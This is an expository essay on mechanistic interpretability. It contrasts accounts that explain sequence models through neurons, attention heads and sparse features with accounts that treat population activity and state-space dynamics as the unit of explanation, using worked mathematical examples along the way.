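# Distributed population computation and the limits of decomposing sequence models into components

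## What it means to divide a computation into parts

A sequence model is a neural network that processes an ordered input, such as the words of a sentence or the successive moments of a signal. A recurrent network takes the input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. A state-space model works similarly but with a simpler, mostly linear update. A transformer, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, handles many positions of a text in parallel and moves information between them. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how activity at one stage produces activity at the next. Nobody writes down the resulting computation, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

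Researchers usually try to understand a network by taking it apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: splitting the network into components, proposing a function for each, and testing the proposals. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) explains why the split comes first. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can inspect a network's behaviour case by case. A programmer who reverse-engineers compiled software faces the same problem and solves it by dividing the machine's memory into variables with separate meanings. Olah thinks that network activity needs to be divided in the same way, and that reverse-engineering a network probably cannot succeed otherwise.

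That leaves open whether every network has such variables to find. Some computations may exist only in the joint activity of many units.

### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

A neuron in an artificial network adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a transformer, the neurons are in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position of the text separately. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the available positions, forms a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result at the current position. Each layer runs several heads in parallel.

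Heads and MLPs communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for every position. If h₀ is the list that encodes the input at the start, then after n layers the stream holds

hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ),

where A and M are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that each A is itself a sum with one term per head. This makes heads look like natural parts. It does not settle whether each term has a job of its own, since two heads could each supply half of something.

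A feature is a direction in a network's activity, roughly a fixed pattern across many neurons, that represents one property of the input or of the computation, such as "this noun is plural". The definition is not firm. Olah objects that if any function of the input counts as a feature, then a "car and cat detector" is as good a feature as a car detector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with it. They also allow features to be curves or surfaces, not only straight directions.

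A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together produce a given behaviour. If the behaviour is verb agreement, for example, a model given "The keys to the cabinet" should assign "are" a higher probability than "is". To find out which components matter, a researcher runs the model on that phrase and on "The key to the cabinet", then repeats the first run with one component's activity replaced by its value from the second. If the preference for "are" falls sharply, the component probably carried information about grammatical number. This method is called activation patching, and it measures a component's importance as the preference for "are" in the normal run minus the preference in the patched run. Ablation is a cruder variant that replaces the component's activity with zero or its average.

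A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activity from the altered input. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. The rest may be unexplained because the search is unfinished or because the computation has no small circuit.

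### State space and the choice of axes

The activity of all the neurons in a layer at one moment can be represented as a point in state space, which has one axis per neuron. For a layer with two neurons, the state space is a plane. A subspace is the set of points reachable from the origin by moving along one or more chosen directions. A basis is a choice of axes for the space, and the neuron axes are one of many possible bases.

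Let a network keep track of two quantities, a and b, with two neurons whose activities are

x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b.

When a = 3 and b = 1, the neurons read 4 and 2. Each responds to both quantities, and somebody who recorded from either one alone would conclude that it mixes them. Now turn the axes clockwise by 45 degrees. The same point has these positions along the new axes:

(x₁ − x₂)/√2 = √2·b and (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = √2·a.

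After the rotation, one axis carries only b and the other only a, apart from a constant factor, although the network has not changed. Ablation also separates a and b along these axes, but not along the individual neurons. Suppose a later stage computes a as half the sum of the two activities and b as half the difference. If x₁ is set to zero, that stage gets (a − b)/2 for a and (b − a)/2 for b, so both are generally wrong. If the a part of the point is removed instead, leaving (b, −b), the stage still recovers b exactly. Ablating a single neuron would therefore not have revealed these parts. A rotation can separate a and b here because the neurons mix them linearly. Separating them would be harder if a neuron carried the product ab.

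Whether the neuron axes deserve special attention depends on the architecture. Elhage and colleagues (2021) pointed out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. The neuron axes inside an MLP are special because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If the two neurons above were ReLUs, the layer would replace a + b with zero whenever the sum was negative, whereas a layer with its axes along a and b would replace each of those values with zero when it was negative. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a basis privileged. A privileged basis is a reason to look for features at single neurons, though features need not align with them.

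Rotation can't give every feature its own axis when a network represents more than two things on a plane, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular axes. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that had to compress twenty features into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the five most important features when every feature was always active, but kept more when features were rarely active. Overlapping features were then seldom active at the same time, and a ReLU at the output could filter out faint interference. No rotation gives each of those features its own axis, but they are still directions. Researchers try to recover them with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses each activity pattern as a sum of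 a few directions from a long learned list.

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things. Superposition produces such neurons because there are more features than neurons, but they can also arise without it, so they are not the proof of superposition that people often take them to be. The neurons x₁ and x₂, for example, each respond to two quantities, even though there are as many neurons as quantities. A network may also encode a property nonlinearly, so that no direction represents it, or give each memorised item an arbitrary code, like a lookup table, with no reusable features. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. The distinction matters in practice because a linear change of coordinates can separate all of a layer's features if there are no more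 features than neurons and the layer holds them as independent directions, but not if they are in superposition.

### Four meanings of "distributed"

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrasted local representation, which uses one unit for each entity, with distributed representation, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. In their view, separate modules would still handle different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside each module, an arrangement they described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". *Distributed Representation* (1989), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pittsburgh, still opened with the complaint that nobody had given a general and systematic account of what distribution is.

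*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, distinguishes two meanings of "distributed", composition and superposition, and sets aside a third. Suppose neurons that are either on or off must represent sixteen coloured shapes, made from four colours and four shapes. Sixteen neurons could do this, one per coloured shape. Eight could also do it, four for colours and four for shapes, with a green square switching on one of each. In this arrangement, which Olah calls composition, several neurons represent each object, but each neuron has a plain meaning. With maximum superposition, four neurons are enough, because four on-off units have sixteen patterns, which can be assigned to the coloured shapes arbitrarily.

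The two strategies compete. A network with m on-off neurons can represent either m features that combine freely or exponentially many items that never occur together, though it can mix the two strategies when only a few features are active at a time. With composition, an investigator has no more parts to list than there are features. In the four-neuron code, a linear readout cannot pick out most colours or shapes.

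Olah sets aside mere rotation, as with x₁ and x₂, because it is trivial: the geometry stays the same. That is fair as a point about geometry, but rotation may be the most misleading case for somebody who studies neurons one at a time.

These distinctions concern how a network holds information at a given moment. "This computation is distributed" can mean more than that, and it helps to separate four claims, each a larger departure from the picture of one part with one job:

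1. No single neuron has a single job.
2. The computation has parts, but they appear only after a linear change of coordinates.
3. No small set of parts carries the computation, yet a short mathematical description of the whole exists.
4. No description much shorter than the network itself exists.

The neurons x₁ and x₂ fit claims 1 and 2. Superposition is close to claim 2 because its parts are still directions, but there are too many of them to serve as axes.

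For claim 3, imagine a thousand ReLU neurons that all receive the same number x, between 0 and 1. Each subtracts its own threshold from x (0.001 for one neuron, 0.002 for the next, and so on up to 1) and outputs the result if it is positive. The layer adds up all the outputs and multiplies by 2/1000. With this many neurons the sum is very nearly an integral,

2 ∫₀ˣ (x − t) dt = x²,

so the layer squares its input. Any ten of the neurons together contribute less than 0.02 to an output that can reach 1. Ablating them one by one would turn up nothing important, and a search for a small circuit would fail, yet "it adds up evenly spaced thresholds to get x²" is a full account in one line. A defender of parts could reply that one direction in state space, the one that weights all the neurons equally, does carry x². But any layer with a linear readout has a direction that carries its output. Finding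 it locates the answer without explaining how the neurons arrive at it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow a vocabulary for such cases from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the algorithm a system follows from the physical pieces that implement it.

Claim 4 would hold for a network that had memorised a random table and had no spare capacity. The table has no pattern, so no summary of it can be much shorter than the table itself.

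### How evidence for one claim passes for evidence of another

Most of the confusion starts with single neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that researchers conflate the finding that neurons are not specialised with the conclusion that the computation has no separable parts. They test for parts at successive levels, first by sorting neurons into groups, then by allowing a rotation, then by allowing any invertible linear map that does not stretch the space too far. At each level, they ablate the candidate parts in recurrent networks and look for a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only task A and removing part B harms only task B. In some networks reputed to lack modules, sorting neurons into groups separated two tasks barely or not at all, while a rotation separated them much better. The mixed neurons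 had been good evidence that neurons are not specialised, but people had taken them as evidence against parts of any kind. The two tasks share no computational requirement, though, so this was a favourable case for finding separate subspaces.

Even claim 1 is less secure for language models than it looked a few years ago. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP computes, and identifies learned features that each track one existing neuron. Some polysemanticity may also be only apparent. *Large-scale Neuron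 Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that many seemingly unrelated responses come from a neuron generalising step by step across related patterns. None of this shows that each neuron has only one function, since a neuron that helps control agreement on one benchmark may have a different function on other text.

Decoding experiments can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting parts that are not there. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover some property from a network's activity. In the sixteen-neuron code for coloured shapes, each neuron stands for a combination such as red circle, and none stands for red alone. A probe for red would still succeed by adding up the activity of the four neurons for red shapes, but Olah doubts that we should say such a code has a "red" feature.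 Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the broader point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that information an observer can decode may play no role in what the network does next.

Ablation comes closer to identifying causes, but its results can also be ambiguous. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song region disrupted singing at once, while permanent lesions caused only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself did. In language models, ablation can instead understate a component's role. After researchers remove an attention head, later components partly compensate, so a head with a definite job can look dispensable. Claim 3 predicts weak ablation effects, but a specialised component with a backup would also produce them.

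Claim 4 is the hardest to support, because the evidence for it is nearly always a failure to find something. If neurons, heads and learned features all leave part of a behaviour unexplained, this shows only that those decompositions have failed. A search for a few important neurons would also fail on the squaring layer, even though that layer can be described in one line.

The component position is that sequence models have parts whose functions can be named, whether neurons, heads or directions, and that where nobody has found the parts, the search has used the wrong coordinates. He and colleagues list its working assumptions: features are the basic unit, weights connect them into circuits, and the same features and circuits recur across models. Claims 1 and 2 are compatible with this position. The population position is that for at least some computations, the joint activity of many units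 is the proper unit of explanation, and a list of parts would mostly reflect the method that produced it. This position depends on claim 3. Claim 4 would weaken both positions equally, since a population account also has to be short to be useful. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective neuron should then ask whether the population can do the computation without it, and those who find a population pattern should ask whether a few neurons would have been enough.

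## The case that heads, neurons and features are the parts

The component position took its present form in research on InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported on thousands of hours of work tracing the network's neurons. It introduced the position's three working assumptions as openly speculative claims: features are the units, circuits are built from them, and both recur across models. The researchers had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, but they had much better evidence for some individual features, many of them single neurons.

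### Features and the weights between them

Their best example is a family of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the next started. According to the weights, a curve detector gets positive input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, each aligned with the curve's tangent at its own point, and negative input from detectors of the opposite orientation. Later neurons use the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights by hand from their own description, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is a demanding test of the description, though Olah and colleagues concede that a curve detector might still have some rare second trigger.

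Attention heads can be treated the same way. In a transformer with one layer of attention and no MLP, two tables over the vocabulary describe a head, apart from its use of word position. One table gives how strongly each word attends to each other word, and the other gives how attending to a word changes the probability of every possible next word. For instance, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and then raise the probability of "mind". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that researchers rebuilt such tables and could interpret roughly 25–75% of the three-word patterns in their best runs, in addition to many entries that only copied a word. The result was sensitive to details of training, and they warned that when under 10% of a table's patterns seem interpretable, those interpretations might be illusory. These models had one to four layers, and whether heads divide the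 work as neatly in large models is an empirical question.

### Why the activity has to be split

Suppose a layer tracks 100 features, each present or absent. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, so a sample of a billion would cover almost none of them. If each feature can be understood separately, a researcher has only 100 features to understand, plus at most 10,000 weights connecting them to another 100 in the next layer. This simplification depends on what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, meaning that the meaning of one feature must not depend on the values of the others.

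Olah came to think that even the small part of the space that real inputs fill is far too large to sample, though he once found that approach attractive. An arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side, for example, and each possibility adds another dimension. Researchers can instead study tiny networks, or the neighbourhood of a single input, but then they give up on understanding a large network as a whole.

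Studying the weights does not avoid the problem either. We can't understand a weight between two neurons without knowing what the neurons represent, just as we can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. Olah therefore considers meaningful variables more important than modularity, the grouping of a network into larger blocks. A program written as one giant function is unpleasant to read, but one whose memory has no coherent variables would be far worse.

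This is a good argument that understanding requires a description that does not grow exponentially with the input, but a weaker one that the description must list separately meaningful variables. For example, the squaring layer in the previous section has a one-line description, and its individual neurons contribute little to that description.

### How superposition rescues the view

Neurons with several unrelated meanings threaten the whole programme. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues said it was not detecting a subtle similarity between cats and cars.

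In the same network, Olah and colleagues found a layer with a clean car detector, which responded to windows above wheels. The next layer spread the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detected dogs. The network had already distinguished cars from dogs, so the mixing was not a failure to do so. Olah and colleagues suggested that sharing saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

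The arithmetic is easiest to see with three features and two neurons. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The layer's activity is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. A later stage reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. The interference between any two of these directions is their dot product, −1/2.

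| True strengths | Activity of the two neurons | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, even though all three features affect the first neuron. When two equally strong features are active together, each is recovered at half strength. A weak feature is lost when a strong one is also active, and all three cancel out when they are active at once.

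Whether this arrangement helps depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, always at strength 1, the triangle's squared error averages about 0.004 per input. A layer that gave two features a neuron each and dropped the third would average 0.05. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle's error rises to 0.56 and the simpler layer's to 0.50, so sharing neurons no longer helps. Elhage and colleagues found that the switch between such arrangements was abrupt in their toy networks. They also measured the fraction of a dimension each feature gets, by dividing its squared length by the total squared overlap of all the features, itself included, with its direction. For the triangle this gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two-thirds of a dimension each.

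Features interfere with each other much less in a high-dimensional space than in a plane. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/64. Fifty other active features of strength 1 would then add noise of about 0.11 to the reading of any one feature, and a modest threshold can remove most of that noise.

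Networks can also compute with features stored this way. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 inputs. When the inputs were rarely active, the networks used superposition to handle more inputs than they had neurons. The researchers concluded that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. A neuron with many meanings would then be a by-product of compression, and the features would still be the network's parts. The researchers said they did not know how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

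### When a dictionary can recover the features

If the parts are there, somebody has to find them without knowing the directions in advance. In the triangle example this is easy. Usually at most one feature is active, so a plot of the layer's activity over many inputs shows points along three rays. Nobody can plot thousands of dimensions, and dictionary learning replaces the plot with an optimisation. It describes each activity pattern y as a sum of directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ, and looks for the values that minimise

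‖y − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The algorithm alternates between finding the strengths for each pattern and adjusting the directions to suit all the patterns. The second term penalises using many features at once, and without it the answer would not be unique. The triangle's three directions add to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 4) all produce the same activity, and the penalty selects the first. If the strengths are not allowed to be negative, it also recovers (1, 1, 0), apart from a slight shrinkage, whereas the simple reading in the table gave (0.5, 0.5, 0).

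A sparse autoencoder is a version that needs less compute because it calculates the strengths in one pass, using a linear map followed by a ReLU. No map of this form can exactly recover every pair of active features on the triangle.

In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues ask when the variables that generated a network's input can, in principle, be recovered from the network's activities. Their preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), sets out the mathematics. They suppose that N variables, such as "there is an elephant", generate an image through an unknown nonlinear process, and that a network turns the image into M activities. To recover the variables from the activities, they combine a theorem about what networks learn with a theorem about sparse signals.

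Reizinger and colleagues (2024) proved the theorem about learning. If a classifier with a linear final layer has reached the best possible value of its training objective, on data that meet certain assumptions, then the whole path from variables to activities is linear, although both halves are nonlinear. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a trained vision model. They added the model's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum came close to its activity for a picture of both. Ten further examples gave the same result, while adding the raw pixels did not work.

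Once the path is linear, compressed sensing applies. This is the theory of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. If at most K of the N variables are active at once, recovery succeeds with high probability when M exceeds roughly

K · log(N/K),

up to a constant. With a million variables and 50 active at a time, this comes to about 500 dimensions. With 1,000 active it comes to about 6,900, more than many language models have in a layer. So the number of features matters much less than how many are active together.

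Since nobody knows the true variables of a real network, the last step is to test whether people can make sense of the recovered ones. In one test, participants see several words that activate the same feature, plus an intruder, and try to spot the intruder. In a 2015 experiment that Klindt and colleagues cite, participants succeeded 57% of the time for the raw dimensions of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and 71% after sparse coding.

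The argument is weakest where it combines the theorems, because their assumptions conflict. The learning theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables (M = N), whereas superposition means there are fewer dimensions than variables (M < N). It also assumes that the variables are dense and lie on a sphere, while compressed sensing needs them to be sparse. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge these conflicts, and add that an object's pose may need a curved representation. Simply adding directions also fails to preserve which property belongs to which object. If the activity for "a blue triangle and a red square" were just the sum of four directions, it would be identical to the activity for "a red triangle and a blue square".

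In practice, different sparse autoencoders often return different features. Klindt and colleagues suspect that the one-pass encoder is at fault rather than the theory, since encoders with an extra layer recover features better. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) compared vision networks with each other and with brains, and found that the match typically improved when sparse codes replaced the networks' own neurons. This offers some further support for the theory, because it is what one would expect if different systems share features but pack them into neurons differently.

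### Whether the rescue was needed

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), now thinks that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata instead blames architectural faults that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made those layers look incoherent. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been interpretable. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of them. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now reads the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* had ruled out that kind of explanation.

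Goodfire, where Cammarata works, has made a similar case for language models. According to a summary by the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This kind of model runs only some blocks of its neurons on each word.

If this holds up, the component view gets simpler, because researchers could study neurons directly without using a dictionary. Not everyone is persuaded. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says less than 0.01% of leading models is understood. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's results, though, because a researcher can identify what makes a neuron fire without knowing how the network uses the neuron's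 output.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues wanted to find every feature because a complete list would let researchers make claims about everything in a network, for instance that no feature to do with deception takes part in certain circuits. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, examines what such a plan assumes. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions. The strong hypothesis is that everything a network represents is a direction, and that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of features would then describe the network completely. Smith doubts that many researchers would defend the strong hypothesis outright but thinks that much of their work relies on it.

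Smith objects that catalogues can grow without adding understanding. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with spare capacity may learn nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, and fail to recover the six directions. In the limit, it could hold one entry per input.

Anthropic's researchers still had reason to want larger dictionaries. Their autoencoder's 13 million features included ones for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model, Claude, could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there. They inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained, most of which might be too rare ever to find, and compared these to dark matter. They may be right, but they assumed that each piece of information in a model has its own feature, which is the point in dispute.

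Smith also denies that a direction must correspond to something in the input. A program's loop counter, for example, has a clear function but corresponds to nothing in the data. A feature's meaning can also depend on the circuit. In small language models, Smith found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural within one circuit, but seemed to represent something more specific when judged by the examples that activated them most.

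Defenders can accept all of this. Olah was already willing to define features as whatever independent units the activity divides into, whether or not humans have a word for them, and a loop counter would qualify. The work on curve detectors examined both what activated them and how later neurons used them. Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Defenders do have to stop judging a feature only by the inputs that activate it.

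Defenders have also relaxed the requirement that a feature be a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found circular features in language models, and moving a model's activity around the circle changed its output predictably. Olah replied in the 2024 *Circuits Updates* that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions. "Midnight on Tuesday" might lie between Tuesday and Wednesday, with distance from the centre giving the strength. Olah thought that most existing methods would still work under this definition, but that researchers would have to start over if addition or scaling failed.

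The hardest objection to answer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the average outcome was better. It represents the decision but perhaps does not represent the reasons anywhere. Smith infers that circuits may come first and that features may sometimes be a by-product of them. Even where a feature exists, naming it may only postpone the explanation. Saying that a model has an Arabic feature does not explain how it recognises Arabic, which might involve anything from checking the alphabet to parsing the grammar.

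A defender can point out that tree search is itself a well-defined algorithm whose variables can be named, such as positions and their estimated values. So the example is evidence against explaining a model with features alone, but not against explaining it with features and the circuits that operate on them, as Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020. This reply seems fair, but most of the explanation then lies in the circuits, and nothing guarantees that they will be small. Some researchers have already switched to dividing up the weights instead of the activity.

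Smith's criticism leaves room for more modest uses of features. One good feature is enough to show that a model represents a particular thing, although showing that the model contains nothing dangerous requires all of them. Large teams have since put less weight on finding every feature. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Smith and six colleagues, announced Google DeepMind's turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, made partly because current safety work needs answers sooner.

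### Where the view stands on the four claims

Most people who hold the component view accept claim 1, that no single neuron has a single job, and explain it by superposition, though Cammarata's results cast doubt even on claim 1. They also accept a broader version of claim 2 that allows overlapping directions as parts.

Proponents of this view reject claim 3, that some computations have a short description and no small set of parts. The curve detectors come fairly close to being such a computation, because one rule describes the whole family, which is that the weights rotate with the orientation. But each neuron responds to curves near one angle, so removing it should mainly affect those curves, whereas removing a neuron from the squaring layer affects almost nothing.

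Claim 4, that no description much shorter than the network exists, would defeat the programme if true, and Anthropic's own estimate of a hundred times 13 million features makes it hard to dismiss. Each feature is a direction with 4,096 entries, so listing them all would take more than five trillion numbers, more than the number of weights in most language models. The natural defence is that only a few features are active on any one input, so the explanation of a particular behaviour could still be short even if the full list of features is long.

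## The case that the population is the unit of explanation

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about brains. The Sherringtonian view is named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing signals from one nerve cell to the next. It explains a mental ability by identifying which cells take part, what each one computes and how they connect. The Hopfieldian view is named after the physicist John Hopfield, whose model networks stored memories in the joint activity of their units. It explains the same ability by describing a state space and how activity moves through it.

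Suppose a monkey watches a field of flickering dots, some of which drift together, and looks left or right to report the direction of the drift. In the Sherringtonian account, cells in a visual area respond to motion and pass their signals to parietal cells, which add up the evidence. The monkey moves its eyes when the total reaches a threshold. But many of the parietal cells show no growing total individually, and it appears only when researchers combine the activity of many cells. A Hopfieldian therefore treats the total as a position in state space and the decision as movement through that space.

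Both sides accept that neurons matter and that they work in groups. Hopfieldians, though, hold that the wiring explains only the shape of the state space, and that this shape explains the behaviour. One argument for this is that the path through state space looks much the same whichever sample of neurons researchers record. Sherringtonians can point to highly selective individual cells, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Hopfieldians answer that such a cell may owe its selectivity to the population it belongs to.

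In the component view of language models, features are directions in state space, as in the Hopfieldian view, but they are connected into circuits much as Sherrington connected cells.

The population view is more than a way to visualize activity only if movement through state space works as a mechanism. Artificial recurrent networks are good for testing this because researchers can read and change any weight.

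### Finding where activity comes to rest

The main method comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012). A recurrent network's weights determine the velocity F(x) at which activity moves from each point x in state space. A fixed point is a point where the velocity is zero. If activity that starts nearby returns to it, the point is an attractor. If activity approaches along most directions but escapes along one or a few, the point is a saddle. Two states on either side of a saddle can end up at different attractors.

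Running a network until it settles finds attractors but misses saddles. Sussillo and Barak instead searched for points that minimise

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²,

starting from many states that the network passes through while doing its task. This search finds both kinds of fixed point, and also slow points, where activity barely moves. Near any of them the dynamics are approximately linear, so they split into independent patterns of activity, called modes, which each grow or shrink at their own rate.

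They tried this on a network of 1,000 neurons with three inputs and three outputs. Each input was usually silent but occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. Each output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs, so the network had to store eight combinations. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination. Sixteen were saddles with a single escape direction, and the other two had four escape directions and no obvious use.

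One test of whether the network used the saddles was to gradually strengthen the pulse that caused a transition between two memories. With each stronger pulse, the activity came closer to a saddle before falling back, until a pulse was strong enough to carry it across to the other memory. This explanation of how the network stores and switches its bits does not refer to any particular neuron.

Another network, with 100 neurons, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could have any size. It therefore had to store two continuous numbers. Sussillo and Barak found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, and the position on the sheet encoded both numbers. When they added random noise to all the recurrent weights, the sheet deteriorated but stayed in roughly the same place, and the network's mean squared error remained below 0.01. (A third network, which they trained to produce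 sine waves, circled around a fixed point instead of settling.)

### One variable from a thousand neurons

Fixed points show what a network's activity does, but they leave open why these weights produce it. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, answered this for networks with especially simple connections. In the simplest case, a rank-one network, the connection from neuron j to neuron i has the weight

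mᵢnⱼ / N,

where N is the number of neurons. The number nⱼ sets how much neuron j contributes to a shared signal, and mᵢ sets how strongly neuron i responds to that signal. In a network of 1,000 neurons, 2,000 such numbers determine a million weights. Hopfield's memory networks add together one term of this kind for each item they store.

Let xᵢ be the total input to neuron i, and let tanh, an S-shaped function, turn it into activity between −1 and 1. With time measured in units of a neuron's own decay time, the network obeys

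dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + mᵢ · (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(xⱼ).

The sum is the same for every neuron, so all of them receive one shared number, each multiplied by its own mᵢ. Any part of the activity that is not proportional to m gets no support from the connections and dies away. What remains has the form xᵢ = k·mᵢ, with a single number k for the whole network. Substituting this into the equation and cancelling mᵢ gives

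dk/dt = −k + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ tanh(mᵢk).

The thousand equations reduce to one equation for k. Anyone who knows k can predict its future without tracking any neuron, so k is a latent variable, a quantity computed from many units that follows its own rule.

The sum in the last equation is an average over neurons, so in a large network it depends only on how the pairs (mᵢ, nᵢ) are distributed. Suppose they come from a Gaussian distribution with means of zero, and that m has a variance of 1. Call the average of mᵢnᵢ over all the neurons the overlap, σ. A standard identity for Gaussian variables then turns the equation into

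dk/dt = −k + σ · k · g(k),

where g(k) is the average slope of tanh across the neurons, at their current inputs. The slope is 1 when k is zero, and it falls towards zero as k grows, because tanh flattens out for strong inputs.

When k is small, this is approximately (σ − 1)k. If the overlap is below 1, k shrinks to zero from any starting value, so the network retains no memory of that value. If the overlap is above 1, k moves away from zero until g(k) falls to 1/σ. For an overlap of 1.5, the average slope reaches two-thirds at k ≈ 0.84 and, by symmetry, at k ≈ −0.84. The network therefore has two stable states and can hold one bit. A brief input in the direction of m pushes k to the upper value, where it stays after the input ends, and a brief input in the opposite direction pushes it to the lower one.

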